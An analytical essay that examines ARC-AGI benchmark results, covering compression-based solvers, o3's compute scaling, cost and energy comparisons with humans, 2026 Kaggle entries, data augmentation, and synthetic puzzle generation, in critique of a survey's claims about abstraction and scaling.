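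The loss resembles the two-part code. Its first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution of z has moved from pure noise. This term is zero for pure noise, which carries no information about the puzzle. The second term, cross-entropy, is small when the network gives the right colours a high probability. A cell adds one bit if its true colour has probability one half, and about a seventieth of a bit if the probability is 99%. The loss only approximates description length, partly because Liao and Gu gave the second term extra weight after finding that this worked better.

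In one puzzle, light blue lines divide the grid into boxes, and the colour of each side box depends on whether it lies above, below, left or right of the centre. After 50 steps the network had copied the lines. By step 350 it was putting the right colours in the right boxes, though untidily. Liao and Gu then found that 14 of the 18 parts of z had dropped to zero information. The other four held the positions of the dividing lines and a table that matched each direction to a colour.

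A few variables inside the network stand in for hundreds of cells, which is the sort of evidence that Krakauer and colleagues asked for. It comes from a puzzle that Liao and Gu picked for illustration, in what they call a lucky run. In some repetitions, one of the four parts also fell to zero, and the network usually got the answer wrong. Liao and Gu had also given z a compartment for information about colours and directions, so the network only had to work out what to put in it.

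### What the designers built in

CompressARC solved 20% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the easier training puzzles. Public puzzles are a fairer test of CompressARC than of a language model, because CompressARC's network starts with random weights and can't have learned the answers beforehand. However, Liao and Gu used the training puzzles to decide what kind of network to build.

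The network has several built-in symmetries. If someone rotates or flips the grids, swaps colours or reorders the demonstration pairs, its computation changes in the same way. By default, it treats red like blue and left like right, and it needs bits in z to tell them apart. A rule that gives each direction its own colour therefore takes more bits than one that treats all directions alike, which is a sensible bias for these puzzles. Other hand-made layers shift a pattern by one cell or carry information across the grid in eight directions.

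Liao and Gu justify all this engineering by description length. The imaginary program includes the network's design once but needs new numbers for every puzzle, so a more elaborate design makes the whole program shorter if it shortens those numbers by more than it adds. This applies the argument for counting shared knowledge once to knowledge that people put in by hand.

It is unclear how much of the 20% comes from the symmetries, since Liao and Gu report no run without them. Their nearest comparison is a U-Net, a standard image network, which scored 0.75% when trained only on each puzzle's demonstration pairs. But the U-Net also lacked the special layers and the description-length loss, and it automatically failed any puzzle whose output differed in size from its input. The gap can therefore be credited only to the design as a whole.

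Liao and Gu's list of CompressARC's abilities is more informative. It can crop, fill in gaps and join dots with lines, and they believe these abilities come from particular layers they designed for the purpose. It can't count, detect whether cells are connected, rotate a shape or repeat an operation many times. The puzzle about the largest object requires grouping connected cells and comparing how many cells each group contains, so CompressARC would probably fail it, even though the rule takes only 30 bits in a suitable vocabulary.

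CompressARC's loss also leaves out the network's 76,000 parameters, counting only z and the errors. Liao and Gu call this omission "somewhat reckless". Even at one bit each, the parameters would take 76,000 bits, whereas listing seven grids of the largest size, enough for three demonstration pairs and a test input, takes only about 21,000. In another of their examples, the information in one part of z dropped sharply while the answer stayed the same, and they think that information had moved into the parameters, which the loss does not count. CompressARC finds codes that are short relative to a network trained on a single puzzle, which is a weaker result than finding a short description of the puzzle.

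### A symbolic program and a shared network

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network that generates candidate rules by evolutionary search. It judges each rule by its errors and complexity, and keeps those that best compress the puzzle. Hand-written pattern-matchers for core knowledge guide the search. People can read every rule AlexNot produces, so the length of its solutions isn't in doubt.

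AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. That is more than 5,000 times cheaper than the NVIDIA system. Case and Danger also combined the two systems, which together scored 31.53% on Kaggle's running leaderboard. They report that the combination beat either system alone, so AlexNot must have solved some puzzles that the neural system missed. The $0.000035 covers only the computation, not the work Case and Danger did to decide which patterns to look for.

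Vakde's model falls between AlexNot and the large language models. It is an eight-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Vakde trained it from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card, using the training puzzles and the demonstration pairs of the test puzzles but not the hidden answers. It solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles for 67 cents, including training. Vakde gives a total cost rather than a cost per puzzle because the network learns all the puzzles together.

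Vakde's model scored 44% when trained on the puzzles together and 20% when trained on each puzzle separately, as CompressARC does. This is a fairly direct test of the claim that puzzles share ideas that a solver should have to encode only once. Liao and Gu had proposed similar joint training for CompressARC but hadn't tried it because it would have slowed their research.

Two other changes lowered the score nearly as much. It dropped to 24% when Vakde replaced the three-dimensional code for each cell's position with a one-dimensional one, and separately to 24% when the network lost the numbers it learns for each puzzle. Those numbers correspond roughly to L(rule given weights), because the shared weights hold what the puzzles have in common and each puzzle's own numbers specify which rule applies.

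Vakde's results give less support to another of the predictions. In the earlier essay, Vakde argued that solvers fail because they compress only the outputs, and that every solver would improve if it also learned to predict the input grids. Vakde's previous model, described in *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, learned to predict them. The newer one doesn't, and Vakde reports that adding input prediction back gives about the same score, around 40%. Vakde also hasn't managed to do without data augmentation, which Vakde called unnecessary in the essay and still dislikes.

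### Why the small systems stop where they do

Liao and Gu's network solved one puzzle in five by preferring short descriptions, using no examples beyond the puzzle itself. Chance or a standard network would solve far fewer. But they had designed the network so that the useful descriptions were already short. Their results therefore support a narrower claim than the one in the blog version of their paper, which says that lossless compression while solving a puzzle is "sufficient to produce intelligent behavior".

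All three small systems do poorly on ARC-AGI-2, where the best private score is now above 90%. CompressARC scores about 4%, Vakde's model 7%, and AlexNot's 13.33%, the last on public puzzles. Nearly all of these puzzles have a short rule, so the small systems must be failing either to express it or to find it.

CompressARC seems both to lack some concepts and to choose wrongly among the answers it finds. The paper lists abilities it is missing, and running it longer doesn't seem to supply them, since it scored 20.75% after 1,250 steps and 20% after 2,000. But when Liao and Gu allow it 1,000 guesses per puzzle instead of two, it scores 33.75%. For some puzzles, then, it had produced the right grid but ranked wrong ones higher, much as a solver might settle on "widest" when the rule was "largest".

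Case and Danger wrote the missing concepts by hand, and Vakde's network learned some from other puzzles. Networks that learn only from ARC data can score higher than 44%. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (2026) reports 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1 for a model that treats the grids as images, trains from scratch on ARC puzzles and adapts to each new one at test time. Frieder's system, which did far better on the harder second version, uses a general language model to bring in much more knowledge from outside ARC. It is the least compact system in this comparison by parameter count, but a large stock of concepts may allow it to write a short program for a new puzzle.

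## What more computing power bought

OpenAI's o3 offers an unusually clean measurement of what extra computation does to an ARC score, because ARC Prize tested it on the same puzzles at two settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) lists the results for 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. With six attempts per puzzle, called samples, o3 solved 75.7% at about $26 each. With 1,024 samples it solved 87.5% at about $4,560 each. The gain for each tenfold increase in cost was therefore

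(87.5 − 75.7) ÷ log₁₀(4,560 ÷ 26) = 11.8 ÷ 2.24 ≈ 5.3 percentage points.

That is about a third of the 15 points in the first premise. Vahdati and colleagues fitted their trend to ten systems that cost between $0.0003 and $44 per puzzle, so o3's expensive run lies far outside their range. They also compared different systems, which may differ in model and method as well as in spending, while o3's two results come from one model using different amounts of computing power. The trend also can't hold near the top of the scale, because it implies that o3 would gain 34 points between $26 and $4,560 per puzzle, when only 24 were left to gain.

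At the slope Vahdati and colleagues report, 15 points per tenfold increase in cost, a system that scores 90.5% for $11.64 per puzzle would reach 100% at about $50. That doesn't support the conclusion they draw from the slope, that scaling up to 100% would be "economically prohibitive". The o3 curve is flatter, and at its 5.3 points per tenfold increase, o3 would have needed about $1.1 million per puzzle to gain the 12.5 points it still lacked.

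ARC Prize also reports, more generally, that a reasoning model's score typically levels off as its thinking time increases. The choice of model can easily affect the score more than the amount spent, as these ARC-AGI-1 results from ARC Prize and the survey show.

| System | Score | Price per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.7% | $0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
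| o3, 6 samples | 75.7% | $26 |
| o3, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 |

### What the extra samples did

o3 used about 56,000 tokens per attempt at both settings (33.5 million tokens for 600 attempts, and 5.7 billion for 102,400). The extra money therefore bought more attempts, not longer ones.

More attempts make the right grid more likely to turn up, but ARC's rules allow only two answers, so the system also has to choose. ARC Prize could only speculate about how o3 worked internally, but a simple vote, in which the most frequent grid wins, shows the difficulty. If a model produces the right grid in 1% of its attempts, the chance that this grid appears at least once is about 6% with six attempts and over 99.99% with 1,024. But in 1,024 attempts it will appear only about ten times, and it will lose the vote if a wrong grid, perhaps the one that follows from "paint the widest object red",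 appears 200 times. Under this scheme, extra samples help mainly when the model already proposes the right rule fairly often, and they don't help at all when it never proposes that rule.

This is why ARC Prize did not attribute o3's result to brute force, despite its cost. GPT-4o had scored 5%, and ARC Prize wrote that "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." That was a judgement, since nobody reported running GPT-4 with thousands of samples and a good way of choosing among them. But it fits results from earlier in 2024, when a leaderboard that allowed a thousand times the Kaggle budget produced no better scores.

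*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes a less favorable view of o3. It argues that ARC puzzles have a very specific structure, because each has a single correct solution and the solver needs only the simplest rule that fits. A system can therefore succeed by using a representation of the problem that it already has, without looking for a new one. This may well be true of ARC-AGI-1, and it explains why more search improves scores at all. But if so, the system already has a usable representation, and the dispute about abstraction is partly about where that representation came from.

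The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the one ARC Prize had tested. In ARC Prize's tests, the released model scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-2 at low and medium reasoning settings and often failed to return an answer at the high setting. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* concluded that more computation doesn't necessarily improve performance. The unfinished runs are weak evidence for that, since we can't tell what the extra reasoning would have achieved. The scores below 3% are better evidence that the search behind o3's ARC-AGI-1 result did not carry over to harder puzzles when computation was limited.

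### The 390-fold fall in cost

A year after o3's test, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored higher than o3's 1,024-sample run at about 1/390 of the price. Vahdati and colleagues think the price fell mainly because of fewer samples, not better reasoning. They point out that cutting o3's samples from 1,024 to six reduced its price 175-fold, but they don't give a sample count for GPT-5.2 Pro.

But o3's six-sample run counts against their explanation. It cost more than twice as much as GPT-5.2 Pro and scored 14.8 points lower. Taking fewer samples had lowered o3's score by nearly 12 points, while GPT-5.2 Pro cut the cost further without a loss in score. If OpenAI did save money by cutting samples, each remaining attempt must have been much more likely to succeed. Extending o3's curve suggests, very roughly, that o3 would have needed about $17,000 per puzzle to match GPT-5.2 Pro's 90.5%.

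The higher success rate has at least two possible causes. GPT-5.2 Pro may have learned more general concepts, or OpenAI may have trained it on more puzzles like ARC's. OpenAI had already trained the tested o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training when it published o3's scores. Vahdati and colleagues rightly complain that companies don't disclose enough for outsiders to separate these causes. But that is a reason to leave the question open rather than attribute the saving to parallel samples.

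### Why price is a poor measure of computation

ARC Prize has priced the same o3 runs at three different rates, though the amount of computation stayed the same. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the original price of the six-sample run on 400 public puzzles as $6,677. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the rates for another OpenAI model, o1-pro, which raised the figure to $66,772. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 costs way, way more than you think*, reported the matching change for the expensive setting, from about $3,000 to about $30,000 per puzzle. In December 2025 ARC Prize adopted o3-pro's rate of $80 per million tokens, which gives the current price of $4,560 per puzzle for that setting.

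ARC Prize's current table seems to mix two of these price lists. Dividing price by tokens gives $80 per million tokens in three rows but about $600 in the fourth, the six-sample run on public puzzles. As a result, the gain on the public set is 8.2 points per tenfold increase in listed price but 4.5 points per tenfold increase in tokens. The semi-private comparison doesn't have this problem because both of its rows use the same rate.

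Prices also vary with a company's profit margin and hardware, and a small model uses less computation per token than a large one. A line fitted through the prices of ten systems reflects all of these differences.

The estimates of human cost are just as imprecise. Vahdati and colleagues value a person's work at $0.30 to $0.60 per puzzle, which is one or two minutes at a median wage. ARC Prize actually paid people, and reported about $5 per puzzle. The survey says even the most efficient frontier models cost 20 to 40 times as much as a person, which matches GPT-5.2 Pro's price divided by the $0.30 to $0.60 estimate. At $5 per puzzle for a person, GPT-5.2 Pro costs a little over twice as much, and Claude Opus 4.6 costs less than half as much. Gemini 3 Flash is cheaper than a person on either estimate.

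### Joules per puzzle

Energy seems a firmer basis for comparison than money because it doesn't depend on prices. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so two minutes of thought takes about 2,400 joules. Vahdati and colleagues describe AI systems as "megawatt-scale" and estimate that they use one million to ten million times as much energy.

Two minutes is a compromise between the average times that the Foundation reports for people, which are 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. At those speeds, a person needs about 600 joules for the first and 6,000 for the second.

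The estimate for AI is hard to reconcile with the prices in the same survey. A million times 2,400 joules is about 670 kilowatt-hours, which would cost $67 at ten cents each. Google charged 17 cents per puzzle for Gemini 3 Flash. Even if all 17 cents had paid for electricity, the model would have used only about 2,600 times as much energy as the person. The survey's estimate could be right for o3 with 1,024 samples, but it can't be right for AI in general unless companies are selling answers for far less than the electricity costs.

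Energy use can be estimated more directly for systems that run on known hardware. Frieder had four L4 processors for twelve hours, and NVIDIA rates each at 72 watts. At full power they would use about 12.4 million joules. Case and Danger describe a Kaggle run as covering 240 semi-private and private puzzles, while the Foundation's budget figure is based on 120, so the energy per puzzle would be between about 52,000 and 104,000 joules. Vakde trained a small network for an hour and a half on an RTX 5090, which is rated at 575 watts, and tested it on 400 puzzles. The human scores in the table are individual averages from the survey, and the four rows don't use the same sets of puzzles.

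| Solver | Test | Joules per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, 30 seconds | ARC-AGI-1 | 600 | 76% |
| Vakde's network, with its training | ARC-AGI-1 | about 7,800 | 44% |
| Person, 300 seconds | ARC-AGI-2 | 6,000 | 60% |
| Frieder's system, without its training | ARC-AGI-2 | 52,000 to 104,000 | 87.22% |

The machines' energy figures leave out cooling and the rest of the computer. Including these might double or triple the figures, but Frieder's system would still use only tens of times as much energy per puzzle as a person does.

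Vahdati and colleagues treat energy use as a criterion of intelligence, not just an engineering concern. Case and Danger's AlexNot is a good test of this. Its 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle probably take a few hundred joules, well below the human figure, but it solves only 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Low energy use per attempt therefore reveals little without the score. Even combined with a high score, it wouldn't be enough to show intelligence, since Chollet's lookup table could be accurate and use little energy.

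### What the human figure leaves out

The 2,400 joules cover only the two minutes of solving. A brain running on 20 watts for 20 years uses about 12.6 billion joules, or 3,500 kilowatt-hours, and during that time a person learns to count, compare sizes and follow instructions. Before that, nervous systems that can pick out and track objects evolved over hundreds of millions of years. An adult who sees at once that the largest object turns red relies on both this learning and these evolved abilities.

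The comparison leaves out training on both sides, which is a fair answer to the charge of bias. The survey's figure for AI excludes the energy that companies spent on training, and training a frontier model takes far more than 3,500 kilowatt-hours. But without training, the comparison covers only the energy each side uses to apply concepts it already has. An adult's 2,400 joules don't measure how much energy people need to discover concepts.

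A better reply to the point about evolution is that the human genome is small. It has about three billion letters of two bits each, so it can carry at most about six billion bits from one generation to the next, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. The weights of Frieder's model come to about 530 billion bits. However long evolution took, it could pass on only a fairly short description of how to build a mind. That is some reason to think that whatever people are born with is compact. This reply doesn't work for childhood, because a child takes in far more information than the genome holds.

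A further objection is that estimates of how much a brain computes vary widely. Commonly quoted figures run from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, depending on what counts as an operation in a neuron. Two minutes of thought would then take about 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁹ operations. A graphics processor that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second would take twelve seconds to match the lower figure and more than a day to match the upper one. People may be finding the rule with very little search, or they may be running a huge search on extremely efficient hardware. They can't tell which by introspection, since most of what a brain does is unconscious.

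Energy use therefore depends on both the amount of computation and the efficiency of the hardware, but only the amount of computation bears on abstraction. If an engineer moved o3 to chips that used a tenth of the power, its energy per puzzle would fall by 90%, but its rules would be no shorter. Vahdati and colleagues could answer that no plausible difference in hardware explains a factor of a million. That would be a strong point if the factor were right, but the factor is only about ten or twenty when we compare Frieder's processors with a person working on the same version of the test.

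### From 24% to 91% within Kaggle's limits

The 2026 Kaggle contest is harder to reconcile with the first premise than anything in o3's results. The winning score on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year, although the contest rules capped what an entry could spend while solving. If each tenfold increase in spending also added 15 points on ARC-AGI-2, a gain of 67 points would require spending about 30,000 times the $0.20 per puzzle that Chollet and colleagues report for the 2025 winner. That is $6,000 per puzzle, while the budget for the whole run was $50.

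In February 2026, Vahdati and colleagues reported that Kaggle entries scored 30 to 60 points below unrestricted systems. They took this as a sign that progress reflected "computational investment as much as architectural insight". By December, Yi-Chia Chen's offline system had passed the highest unrestricted score they had reported, Gemini 3 Deep Think's 84.6%, though on a different set of hidden puzzles.

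Faisal attributes the year's results in general to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, but neither Faisal nor EconoTimes describes how Chen's system works. Frieder gives more detail about the entry that scored 87.22 on the semi-private puzzles. That entry's base model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has 176 billion parameters. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the model would need 352 gigabytes of memory, but four L4 processors have 96 gigabytes in total.

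Frieder made the model fit in three ways. The model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token, so Frieder removed some of the experts (pruning). Frieder then stored each of the remaining experts' weights in three bits (quantization) and trained the compressed model to imitate the original, to recover some of the lost quality (distillation).

The compressed model then works on each puzzle as several independent agents. Each agent has its own workspace, where it writes a program to transform the input grid and then tests it on the demonstration pairs. On the red-object puzzle, one agent might write a program that paints the widest object and another a program that paints the largest, and both would pass. A refiner then inspects the agents' solutions and revises the candidate outputs before the system submits two. These agents can run a rule and see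 whether it reproduces the known grids, whereas o3, as far as ARC Prize could tell, had to judge rules stated in ordinary language.

Much of Frieder's work went into speed. A small "drafter" model guesses the next tokens so that the large model can check several at once, and the system keeps part of each agent's history in the computer's main memory to free space on the graphics processors. At least one submission also used weights that Frieder had trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Frieder chose the title *No Silver Bullets* because he concluded that the score came from many complementary choices rather than any single component.

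### Less computation, or computation spent earlier

These results may mean that ARC-AGI-2 never required huge spending per puzzle. Twelve hours for 240 puzzles leaves three minutes each, or six if there were only 120, and people take about five. On this reading, systems improved between 2025 and 2026 because they proposed better rules and had better ways of checking them. Frieder's agents also write each rule as a program that other people can examine. This is roughly what we would expect if the abstraction account were right.

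The other reading is that the computation moved into training, which Kaggle's limits don't cover. Frieder's model has 44 times as many parameters as the one behind the NVIDIA team's winning entry in 2025, and the reinforcement learning took place before the timed run began. The drafter and the memory management also help the model produce more tokens per hour, so the same processors can carry out a larger search than they could a year earlier.

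ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs, which came second on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026, attributed its gains on the interactive games to better base models and those models' ability to take in images. The team also found that hand-made tools lowered its results. This is one team's account of a different test, but it suggests that at least some of the progress came from companies that train large models rather than from the contestants.

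The Kaggle results show that a system can score high on ARC-AGI-2 without heavy spending on each puzzle. They don't rule out that a high score requires heavy spending on training. Increasing a model's size is not enough by itself, since basic language models grew enormously before 2024 with little effect on their ARC scores. A small model can make some progress, since the 76-million-parameter network beat the 2025 winner's score. But it scored 35.69%, far below Frieder's 87.22%, and much of the difference may come from Frieder's pretrained model. That model might have learned general concepts such as "largest" and "enclosed", or it might have been trained on many similar puzzles.

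Anyone could test whether the winners' scores came mostly from training or from their methods by running the same methods with older or smaller base models. A sharp drop in scores would mean that training was mostly responsible. The code and methods should be available, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* requires entrants to publish them before they can collect a prize.

Vahdati and colleagues treat high cost as a sign that a system lacks compressed representations, so low cost should be some evidence that it has them. Frieder's system solves most ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with perhaps ten or twenty times the energy a person uses, before cooling and other overheads. If they reject this as evidence because training the base model took so much energy, they would also have to add the energy used in 20 years of growing up to the person's 2,400 joules.

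## Data augmentation and synthetic puzzles

In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), Nguyen and Trinh count 1,147 different public puzzles in the first two versions of ARC-AGI. Neural networks usually need far more training examples than that, so contestants make their own. They alter existing puzzles, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping colours, which is called data augmentation. They also generate synthetic puzzles, which have new rules. Vahdati and colleagues' second premise, that the small systems need made-up puzzles, rests on both kinds. Besides the 266,000 synthetic puzzles, they count 3.2 million augmented samples for the 2025 Kaggle winner.

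### A million copies of one puzzle

The invented puzzle about the largest object can appear in eight orientations: four rotations and the mirror image of each. Its grids use six colours, including black, which can be replaced with six of the ten available colours in 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 151,200 ways. This gives 8 × 151,200 = 1,209,600 versions of the puzzle. In one of them, all the grids are rotated a quarter turn, the background is yellow and the largest object turns green. Every grid in the puzzle must be changed in the same way, or the demonstrations would contradict each other.

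These copies add very little information. Given the original, about 20 bits are enough to specify any one of them, and a few lines of code can produce them all. But they affect what a network learns. When the grids are turned on their side, the rectangle and the yellow line in the first pair are both three cells wide. "Paint the widest object" no longer picks out a single object, while "paint the largest object" still works. A network that has to solve all the copies will therefore do better with area than with width.

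Augmentation can therefore break the tie between "largest" and "widest", which description length alone could not. The deciding information comes from the people who made the copies. They already knew that a puzzle remains valid when its directions and colours change, and the network learns this from the copies. In the terms of Chollet's formula, the network receives their prior knowledge as experience.

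Designers can also build the same knowledge into the network itself, as Liao and Gu did with CompressARC. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a network that treats all colours alike by design. The network trained on eight orientations of each puzzle and no colour swaps, yet performed about as well as the Tiny Recursive Model, which uses extensive colour augmentation. The models in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) train on 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle. A large number of augmented samples may therefore reflect the type of network more than the number of ideas it had to learn.

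The assumption that colours are interchangeable isn't quite true of real ARC puzzles. Black is the most common colour in about two thirds of the inputs in the ARC-AGI-2 training set, presumably because designers like it as a background. Swapping black with other colours removes that clue, and Nguyen and Trinh left black unchanged in one of their training sets.

### Answering altered copies and voting

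MindsAI, the team with the best Kaggle score of 2024, also used altered copies to answer puzzles. *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater* (Cole and Osman, 2025) describes the procedure. A program rotates or flips the whole puzzle, the network answers it, and the program undoes the change to the answer. After several rounds, the program selects the grid that came up most often.

Suppose a network tends to pick up on width before area. In four of the eight orientations, width fits the demonstrations, so the network wrongly paints the blue line in the test input. In the other four, width doesn't fit, and the network may find area instead and paint the grey square. If it does, the vote is four to four, and since ARC allows two answers, the system gets the point. Cole and Osman think voting works because a puzzle has many wrong answers and only one right one, so mistakes tend to be spread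 across different answers.

MindsAI combined voting with test-time training, using practice material made from the hidden puzzle. On the red-object puzzle, the program would set aside the third demonstration pair and have the network predict its output from the first two pairs. It would then do the same with the other pairs, recolour and rotate everything, and shuffle the order.

Cole and Osman report scores for three sizes of network on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles:

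| Network | Direct answer | Voting | Test-time training and voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, full set of practice puzzles | 5% | 13% | 39% |
| Small, about a tenth of the practice | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| Large, about a tenth of the practice | 10% | 18% | 26% |

The abstract gives the medium network's gains as 260% and 300%, but these are ratios of the new score to the old, since 13 is 2.6 times 5 and 39 is three times 13. A later version, with more training and other improvements, reached 58%.

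The gain from voting is mild evidence against abstraction. A network whose representation of "largest object" did not depend on direction would give the same answer in every orientation, so voting would change nothing. But voting accounts for only part of the rise from 5% to 13%, because those runs also used beam search, which follows several partial answers at once.

Cole and Osman draw the opposite conclusion from test-time training. They argue that critics look only at the finished network, when the system that solves the puzzle also includes the procedure that adjusts the network's weights. They believe this combined system creates new abstractions for puzzles nobody has seen before. They say that training beforehand teaches general habits, such as preferring simple transformations and checking an idea against every example, rather than "leaking" solutions.

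The table gives them some support. The large network was better at answering directly, but the medium one, which had about ten times as much training beforehand, gained 26 points from test-time training, while the large one gained eight. If the extra training had mainly stored solutions, it should have helped most with direct answers. Instead, it seems to have made the network better at learning from a new puzzle. The comparison would be more convincing if the two networks had been the same size.

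Cole and Osman also mention that a network may already have the right rule but get a cell or two wrong, in which case test-time training helps only by making it more precise. Their scores can't distinguish this from the discovery of a new rule, because ARC gives no credit for a nearly correct grid. Counting how many of the newly solved puzzles were near misses before the training could separate the two.

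### How NVARC made its puzzles

The NVIDIA team that won in 2025 called its entry NVARC. Its method had five steps:

1. Language models broke puzzles down into concepts and mixed them to describe new ones. Mixing "find the largest object" with "count the holes", for example, might produce something like the harder version of the red-object puzzle.
2. Language models wrote code for the new puzzles. The team ran the code to produce grids and kept the puzzles that passed its checks.
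3. The team made altered copies of the puzzles.
4. It trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on them, after cutting the model's vocabulary to 16 symbols, mainly the ten colours and some markers.
5. During the contest run, the system applied test-time training to each hidden puzzle.

The entry also included an improved version of the Tiny Recursive Model.

NVARC's published repository lists 103,000 synthetic puzzles and 3.2 million augmented ones. Nguyen and Trinh, who used a later release, count 104,539 puzzles, not all of them synthetic, and 3.26 million samples, or about 31 per puzzle. Both puzzle counts are far below the 266,000 in the second premise. Vahdati and colleagues mention 103,000 "valid" puzzles elsewhere in their survey, so 266,000 is probably the number of candidates before checking. If so, about 39% of them passed, and the model was trained on well under half as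 many puzzles as the premise says.

NVIDIA explains that elaborate reasoning would not fit within Kaggle's time limit, so the team moved it "offline into a synthetic data pipeline". It says the final models "only needed to recognize and adapt patterns". NVIDIA thus comes close to conceding the second premise, since larger models combined the concepts in advance and the small one was trained on the results, much as the program in Chollet's example gets its solution from an engineer.

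But the system still does a good deal after the small model receives a hidden puzzle. According to Nguyen and Trinh, the released version first trains a set of added weights on 128 altered copies of the demonstrations, in eight orientations and 16 colourings. It then gives the model 16 altered versions of the test input and keeps every answer grid with a probability above 20%, which limits each version to four candidates. For a 10-by-10 grid, passing this threshold takes an average probability of about 98% per cell. The system then reverses the alterations, scores each candidate by its probability in eight new versions, and submits the best two.

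The whole process takes between nine and 23 minutes per puzzle on one graphics processor. The model averaged 28.96% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with test-time training and search, and scored 10.42% in a single run without them. Even after practice on 100,000 puzzles, the model evidently needed these steps to solve most of the puzzles it eventually solved.

### Whether more puzzles help

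In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked at where the useful knowledge in synthetic puzzles comes from. They began with 100 programs written by hand, called seeds. Each seed solves one ARC training puzzle, can generate new input grids for it and includes a comment explaining the idea. A language model combined the comments into descriptions of new puzzles and wrote code for them, using similar seeds as examples.

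Li and colleagues varied the number of seeds and the number of synthetic puzzles separately. With 100 seeds, scores kept rising as the number of synthetic puzzles grew to 100,000, but with 40,000 synthetic puzzles, adding seeds soon stopped helping. The researchers conjecture that each seed introduces a few core concepts, and that a modest number of seeds covers nearly all the concepts that matter.

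If they are right, the concepts behind ARC fit into a fairly small collection of programs, but a network needs many examples to learn to use them. This result is awkward for both accounts because large amounts of data can teach a small set of reusable ideas, as the abstraction account holds, but people had already put those ideas in the seeds. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't become more competent by solving new problems, and that they would find it more compelling if it discovered the seeds' knowledge for itself.

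The quality of the puzzles mattered as well as their number. When GPT-4 replaced the cheaper GPT-4o mini in writing the descriptions, the score rose from 19.5% to 26.5%, still with 100,000 puzzles. For their final system, Li and colleagues added 60 seeds and assembled 400,000 puzzles. About 100,000 of these came from generators that another researcher, Michael Hodel, had written by hand.

Nguyen and Trinh tested the second premise more directly by training NVARC's model further. They built a generator that assembles rules from a fixed set of operations, such as choosing an object by its area or width, filling its holes and drawing the result. The generator keeps a rule only if it behaves differently from earlier ones, and keeps a puzzle only if closely related rules fail on at least two of its six pairs. The red-object puzzle would be rejected because "widest" fails only on the test pair.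 The generator produced 95,993 puzzles from 12,000 rules. They also used some simpler generators.

| Further training for NVARC's model | Semi-private ARC-AGI-2 score | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.96% | 4 |
| Real puzzles only | 31.72% | 22 |
| Real puzzles and 95,993 synthetic ones | 28.61% | 1 |
| Real puzzles and 5,580 synthetic ones | 28.06% | 1 |
| Mainly 36,000 synthetic puzzles of all grid sizes | 26.88% | 2 |

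The real puzzles were the 1,147 public ones, many of which appeared twice. Training on them raised the average by nearly three points. Repeated runs of the same system typically differ by about two points, so a single row of the table is weak evidence, but every model given extra synthetic puzzles scored below the one trained on real puzzles alone.

The model that practised on 36,000 synthetic puzzles became much better at that family of puzzles, but none of the skill carried over to real ARC puzzles. Its score on new puzzles from the same generator rose from 5.8% to 61.7%, while its score on a sample of 47 real ARC puzzles went from nine correct answers to eight.

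The scaling account would predict this pattern, although the synthetic puzzles may just have been too unlike ARC. In Nguyen and Trinh's main collection, every input has six colours and a colour key along its border. Only 10% of the outputs have the same shape as their input, compared with 70% in the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set. Nobody checked whether people could solve these puzzles. The real puzzles, by contrast, included 120 that ARC Prize had designed to resemble the hidden ones.

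The experiment also started from a model already trained on NVARC's 100,000 puzzles, so it measures the value of additional puzzles and doesn't show how well the model would have done with none. Li and colleagues, who started from a general language model, found that more synthetic puzzles did help. The most likely explanation is that synthetic puzzles help only while they introduce unfamiliar concepts or familiarize a model with the format. If so, the number of synthetic puzzles is a poor measure of how much a system depends on them.

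### Writing a program or drawing the answer

Li and colleagues trained two copies of the same 8-billion-parameter language model on the same puzzles. One copy learned to write a program that turns inputs into outputs, and the other learned to produce the answer grid directly. They call the first approach induction and the second transduction. Because the copies shared a starting model and training puzzles, one might expect them to solve the same test puzzles.

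In the experiments with 100 seeds, one copy failed on most of the puzzles that the other solved. Retraining with different random starting weights changed little, so the difference wasn't due to chance. In the final system, program-writing solved 38% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, and direct prediction with test-time training solved 39.25%. Together they solved 54.375%. The combined system used a program's answer if some program reproduced all the demonstrations, and otherwise used direct prediction.

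Programs did better at counting and at combining several operations, while direct prediction did better at perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. Perhaps both copies had learned the same concepts and differed only in what they could do with them, since counting is easy to write in Python, unlike a vague visual resemblance. Even if so, the concepts were less transferable than a person's. Someone who understands "more horizontal than vertical" can normally both recognize such a shape and explain how to test for one.

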